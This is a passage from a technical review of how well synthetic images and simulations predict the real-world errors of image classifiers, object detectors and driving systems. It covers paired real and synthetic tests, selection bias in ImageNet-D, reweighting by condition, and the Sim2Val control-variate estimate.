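| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

The models ranked in the same order on the synthetic images and the real photographs. Gemini came first in all 10,000 random resamplings of each set, though the order of the other three was uncertain. The scores differed between the sets. Each model found about as much debris per image in both but made more false detections on the synthetic images. A tester who relied on the synthetic images would have overestimated Rex-Omni's false detections by a factor of five.

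The second test gave a different result. It ran four detectors for vehicles and pedestrians on 1,610 real drone photographs and 446 generated pictures of scenes such as illegal parking and water rescue. All four scored higher on the generated pictures, but their ranking changed. Faster R-CNN fell from first place to last, with its average precision rising only from 20.5 to 26.4 out of 100, while RF-DETR rose from 19.1 to 39.1 and took first place. The change in ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the detectors' scores on real photographs were within 2.2 points of each other and the two sets showed different kinds of scene.

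Synthetic images were harder than real ones in one test and easier in the other, so no fixed correction can turn a synthetic error rate into a real one. *What's in Common?* (2025) reports that synthetic images were generally harder for multimodal models, perhaps because they included unusual backgrounds and object sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that, for models trained on generated images, higher error on synthetic test images tended to go with higher error on real ones. But it also warns that a model can do badly on real images without any sign of it in the synthetic results.

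### Driving tests in simulation and on real vehicles

A simulation can mislead a tester by producing failures that don't happen in reality (false alarms) or by missing failures that do (false confidence). *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this problem. Of these, 94% reported some way of measuring the gap between simulation and reality or validating a remedy, but only 61 studies used measures from more than one of four areas: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. The review points out that making a simulation more realistic doesn't establish that its results match those of physical tests.

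*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested two driving systems on one small indoor vehicle and found both kinds of mistake. One system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and speed commands. The other located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path. The table gives the number of failed runs, meaning collisions or departures from the lane.

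| System and course | Full simulation | Real vehicle, simulated sensor data | Real vehicle, rendered objects added to real sensor data | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The camera system's failures on the difficult course were false alarms. They persisted with the real vehicle and simulated images but disappeared with real camera images containing rendered objects, so the simulated images probably caused them. The network had trained only on real camera footage, which may be why it performed badly on simulated images.

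In the other two rows, the simulation created false confidence. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed every run in simulation and in reality. Its real-world failures therefore came from sensing, which the simulation had made too easy.

With three to eight runs per cell, the failure rates are rough, but the pattern favours tests that keep as much real sensor data as possible. An edited photograph keeps more of that data than a fully rendered scene, provided the editor leaves most of the picture unchanged. Participants from driving companies in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulation good enough for testing how a car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing its perception. This concern also applies to image classifiers, because their output depends entirely on the image.

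Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a full-size car and a detailed digital copy of a test track. In the copy, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed and hesitated. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated, then repeated selected cases on the real track with a dummy.

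Five of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulations were also unsafe, including one collision, while 93.3% of those based on safe simulations were safe. The simulation was clearly informative, but with only eight runs based on unsafe simulations, the 95% confidence interval for the share of simulated failures that also occur on the track is about 31% to 86%.

### Rebuilding a scene and photographing a plate

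The most direct check for image classifiers is to build the synthetic scene and photograph it. Leclerc and colleagues did this for 3DB in a studio room. They had 3D models of the room and of a set of real objects, and used 3DB to find poses and positions in which a ResNet-18 classified the objects correctly or incorrectly. For each object, they chose five correctly classified renders and five misclassified ones, then placed the real object in the same position and used a phone app to line up the camera with the render.

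The classifier's results on the render and the photograph agreed (both right or both wrong) in 85% of cases. Random guesses would have agreed about half the time. Agreement was higher for objects with simple materials, such as a bowl, a mug and a sandal, than for metallic ones such as a hammer and a drill.

This is good evidence that many of 3DB's failures weren't caused by the renderer. But the conditions were favourable, since the researchers had copied the actual objects and room and adjusted the textures by hand. The result also applies only to particular objects in one room, so it doesn't show how often ResNet-18 misclassifies mugs in general.

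A failure can also carry over to real photographs even when the tester has explained it wrongly. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to make "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates. Blaming the grass would be a mistake, because almost all the generated plates were empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them.

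To separate the two causes, Vendrow and colleagues used Textual Inversion to teach an image generator a new "word" for each ImageNet class from that class's training photographs. Using the word for "plate" in the prompt produced plates more like those in ImageNet. The classifier recognised 90% of these plates in ordinary pictures, 75% in the grass and 6% when the plates were empty. Removing the food therefore reduced recognition far more than adding the grass.

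They also photographed real plates as a check, with and without food, on a table and in the grass. They report the classifier's answers for individual photographs but no error rate, so these pictures support the explanation but don't show how large the effect is.

Searching the web for real photographs might not have exposed the mistake. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for plates with utensils, almost all the plates they found were empty too. If a search for plates in the grass gave similar results, the classifier would fail on many of the photographs, which would seem to confirm that grass was the problem. Real photographs can test a particular cause only if they match in other respects.

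### Turning errors into an error rate

An error rate depends on which pictures the classifier receives. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define a driving system's probability of failure as a sum over all possible scenarios, with each one weighted by how often it occurs in use. For a classifier and a list of conditions that don't overlap, this becomes

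error rate in use = sum over conditions of (share of photographs × error rate under that condition)

In this invented example, a phone app identifies dogs in three kinds of surroundings.

| Condition | Share of photographs | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 70% | 4% | 2.8 points |
| Indoors | 28% | 6% | 1.7 points |
| Snow | 2% | 40% | 0.8 points |
| Total | 100% | | 5.3% |

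A test set with equal numbers of each condition would give an error rate of 16.7%, about three times too high. The same app would have an error rate of 22.6% at a ski resort where 20% of the photographs show grass, 30% are indoors and 50% show snow.

The weights also affect which repair helps most. For the original users, halving the error rate in snow would lower the total by 0.4 points, but reducing the error rate on grass from 4% to 3% would lower it by 0.7. Zhao and colleagues make this point with an old study of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A system with many such faults can still be reliable, and fixing them hardly makes it safer.

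Image generators don't by themselves match how often things appear in real photographs. In the scenes that Zhi and colleagues examined, pedestrians appeared in 81% of real pictures of illegal parking but in none of the synthetic ones. Only 0.35% of the objects in the synthetic water rescue pictures were as small as the smallest quarter of those in the real pictures. Small objects are often hard to detect, so a test that leaves them out may make a detector look better than it is.

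Filtering can change the balance further, as it did with Gemini's edits. About 80% of Vendrow and colleagues' images with grass passed their automatic checks, compared with 30% of those with a person added.

Reweighting can correct how often each named condition appears, but not differences between synthetic and real images within a condition. If a generator always draws deep snow and real users mostly photograph a light dusting, a 40% error rate on the synthetic snow images may be wrong for real ones.

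Search makes the problem worse because its flip rate rises with the number of attempts, as it did with the colour shifts on CIFAR-10. Suppose a random small change to a photograph has a 1% chance of causing an error. A program that tries 250 independent changes to each photograph will find at least one error for about 92% of photographs, so its flip rate is a poor guide to the 1% error rate that a user would experience.

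Zhao and colleagues distinguish debug testing, done to find faults to fix, from acceptance testing, done to judge whether a system is ready for use. Acceptance testing requires test cases in the same proportions as in real use. A latent-space search is a form of debug testing.

### Selecting images that several models misread

A test set can have the same bias even if no search program altered its images. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to draw objects from 113 classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. The generated pictures were mostly easy. One version of CLIP recognised 94% to 96% of them, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs.

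To make the test harder, the researchers kept only the images that four classifiers all misclassified. These classifiers, three versions of CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50, served as surrogates for the models to be tested later. People then removed images that were invalid or didn't clearly show the intended object, leaving 4,835. A ResNet-101 was 12.6% accurate on this set, compared with 67.7% on ImageNet.

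The drop of 55 points is partly due to how the images were selected, because a fifth classifier is likely to misclassify an image that four others got wrong. As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to real ImageNet photographs.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs that the surrogates misread | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
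| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that synthetic images are about as good as natural ones at revealing failures in new models. The table also suggests that selection alone could explain the whole drop in accuracy, since the selected photographs were even harder for models than ImageNet-D. But some of those photographs may have had wrong labels, while the human check should have removed mislabeled images from ImageNet-D.

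Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B and a surrogate each misread 100 of 1,000 images. A shares 80 of its errors with the surrogate, and B shares 20. If the test keeps only the images the surrogate misread, A scores 20% and B scores 80%, although both score 90% on the full set.

The surrogates would all score zero on ImageNet-D before any correction of labels, whatever their overall accuracy. Models that resemble them may also be at a disadvantage. This bias doesn't explain every difference. Three of the four surrogates were versions of CLIP, yet the other CLIP models scored about 22%, compared with 8% to 13% for the ordinary classifiers.

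The figures for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 aren't comparable with those for the ordinary classifiers. These two models answer questions about pictures, and they had to choose between only two labels, the right one and the wrong one that CLIP scored highest. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so LLaVA did no better than chance on ImageNet-D.

A set of difficult images is useful for finding a model's weaknesses. To compare models fairly, a tester should also report each model's accuracy on a random sample of the images from which the difficult ones were selected.

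### Correcting synthetic results with a small real sample

A tester often has a few real photographs and thousands of synthetic images. An error rate measured on the real photographs is unbiased but imprecise. Using the synthetic images gives a more precise estimate, but it may be wrong for real photographs. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two samples using control variates, a standard statistical method that uses one measurement to reduce the uncertainty in a related one.

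The method needs n pairs, each with a real result F and a synthetic result G for the same scene, and k further synthetic results. For a classifier, F and G can be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The estimate is

real average + β × (average of the k further synthetic results − synthetic average in the pairs)

If the synthetic images in the pairs happen to be easier than the much larger synthetic sample, the real photographs were probably easier than usual too, so the formula raises the estimate. The best value of β is

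β = k / (k + n) × covariance(F, G) / variance(G)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester has 200 real photographs of dogs in snow and makes a synthetic version of each scene. The classifier gives these results:

| | Synthetic wrong | Synthetic right |
|---|---|---|
| Real wrong | 24 | 6 |
| Real right | 16 | 154 |

The error rate is 15% on the real photographs and 20% on their synthetic versions. On another 3,800 synthetic images, it is 24%. The covariance is 0.12 − 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.09, and the variance of G is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. This gives

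β = 3,800 / 4,000 × 0.09 / 0.16 = 0.534

estimate = 15% + 0.534 × (24% − 20%) = 17.1%

The 95% confidence interval narrows from about 10–20% with the real photographs alone to about 13–21%. The synthetic figure of 24% would clearly have been too high an estimate.

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the paired results. The variance of the new estimate is

(variance of F / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

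In the example, ρ is 0.63. The next table shows how many real photographs would be needed to get the same precision without synthetic images, again with 200 pairs and 3,800 further synthetic images.

| Correlation | Equivalent number of real photographs |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 201 |
| 0.30 | 219 |
| 0.63 | 321 |
| 0.90 | 868 |

Luo and colleagues got results near both ends of this range. In their driving test, they measured the car's distance to the nearest other vehicle at intersections, both in recorded drives and in a simulator's reconstructions of them. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. With 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 further simulations, the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives.

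In a test of how closely a four-legged robot followed speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by about 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62. But the training used 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

The scenes that are harder in the synthetic version need to be harder in the real version too. One version can be harder overall, because a constant difference cancels out of the formula. Two test sets with similar average error rates may not agree on which scenes are harder, and the tester can't check this without paired images.

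The pairs and the extra synthetic images must also both represent the population of scenes that the tester wants to know about. Flips from a search and images selected because surrogates misread them don't meet this condition. The method estimates only an average, so a rare but dangerous failure may hardly affect the result.

Prediction-powered inference applies similar ideas when a program can supply labels that would otherwise take human effort. For a large set of flips, F could be a person's label for whether an image is a genuine error, and G an automated judge's label. People would label a random sample, and the judge would label every image. If the judge's labels often differed from people's, they would add little precision, but they wouldn't bias the estimate.

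### Better accuracy after retraining

Another way to check synthetic failures is to train a new version of the classifier on similar images and test it on real photographs. If its accuracy improves, the synthetic images must have contained something useful for recognising real ones. The test photographs must be new to the classifier, and another version should train on more ordinary photographs for comparison, since any additional training may help.

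Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with a ResNet-18. One of their test sets, ObjectNet, contains real photographs of objects in varied surroundings.

| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| More ImageNet photographs | 59.8% | 24.8% | 10.4% |
| Generated images | 56.6% | 26.1% | 27.9% |

The generated images helped 1.3 points more than extra photographs on ObjectNet, but less than extra photographs on ImageNet. Their effect on ImageNet-D was about four times as large as on ObjectNet, so the synthetic test overstated the benefit for real photographs.

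Training on the extra images improved accuracy on real photographs even though the surrogate models had recognised those images correctly. An improvement after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the original failures occur in reality. The benefit may come from more varied backgrounds or from more examples of the object.

Smutny and Jones added rendered images to real training photographs, tested only on real ones, and found no consistent change in test accuracy. For detecting faulty welds, the accuracy of the larger of their two networks rose from 82.1% to 86.8% at the best mixture. For telling cats from dogs, the smaller network went from 91.9% to 91.8%. Choosing the best mixture by its test score makes the gain on welds look somewhat larger than it would be on new photographs.

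Higher accuracy on synthetic images alone is poor evidence that a model will do better on real photographs, and part of DILLEMA's retraining result has this weakness. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on pictures from the image generator Qwen recognised 97.9% of new pictures from that generator but only 9.9% of real photographs. The same kind of network trained on ImageNet photographs recognised 73.0% of the real ones.

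A narrower experiment would give better evidence about a particular weakness. A tester could train two classifiers, adding generated images of howler monkeys among orange leaves to one training set and the same number with green leaves to the other. If the classifier trained with orange leaves does better on real autumn photographs but no better on summer ones, the original failure probably came from a real dependence on leaf colour. If neither improves, the weakness may still be real, because the generated images may have been too few or too unlike photographs to correct it.
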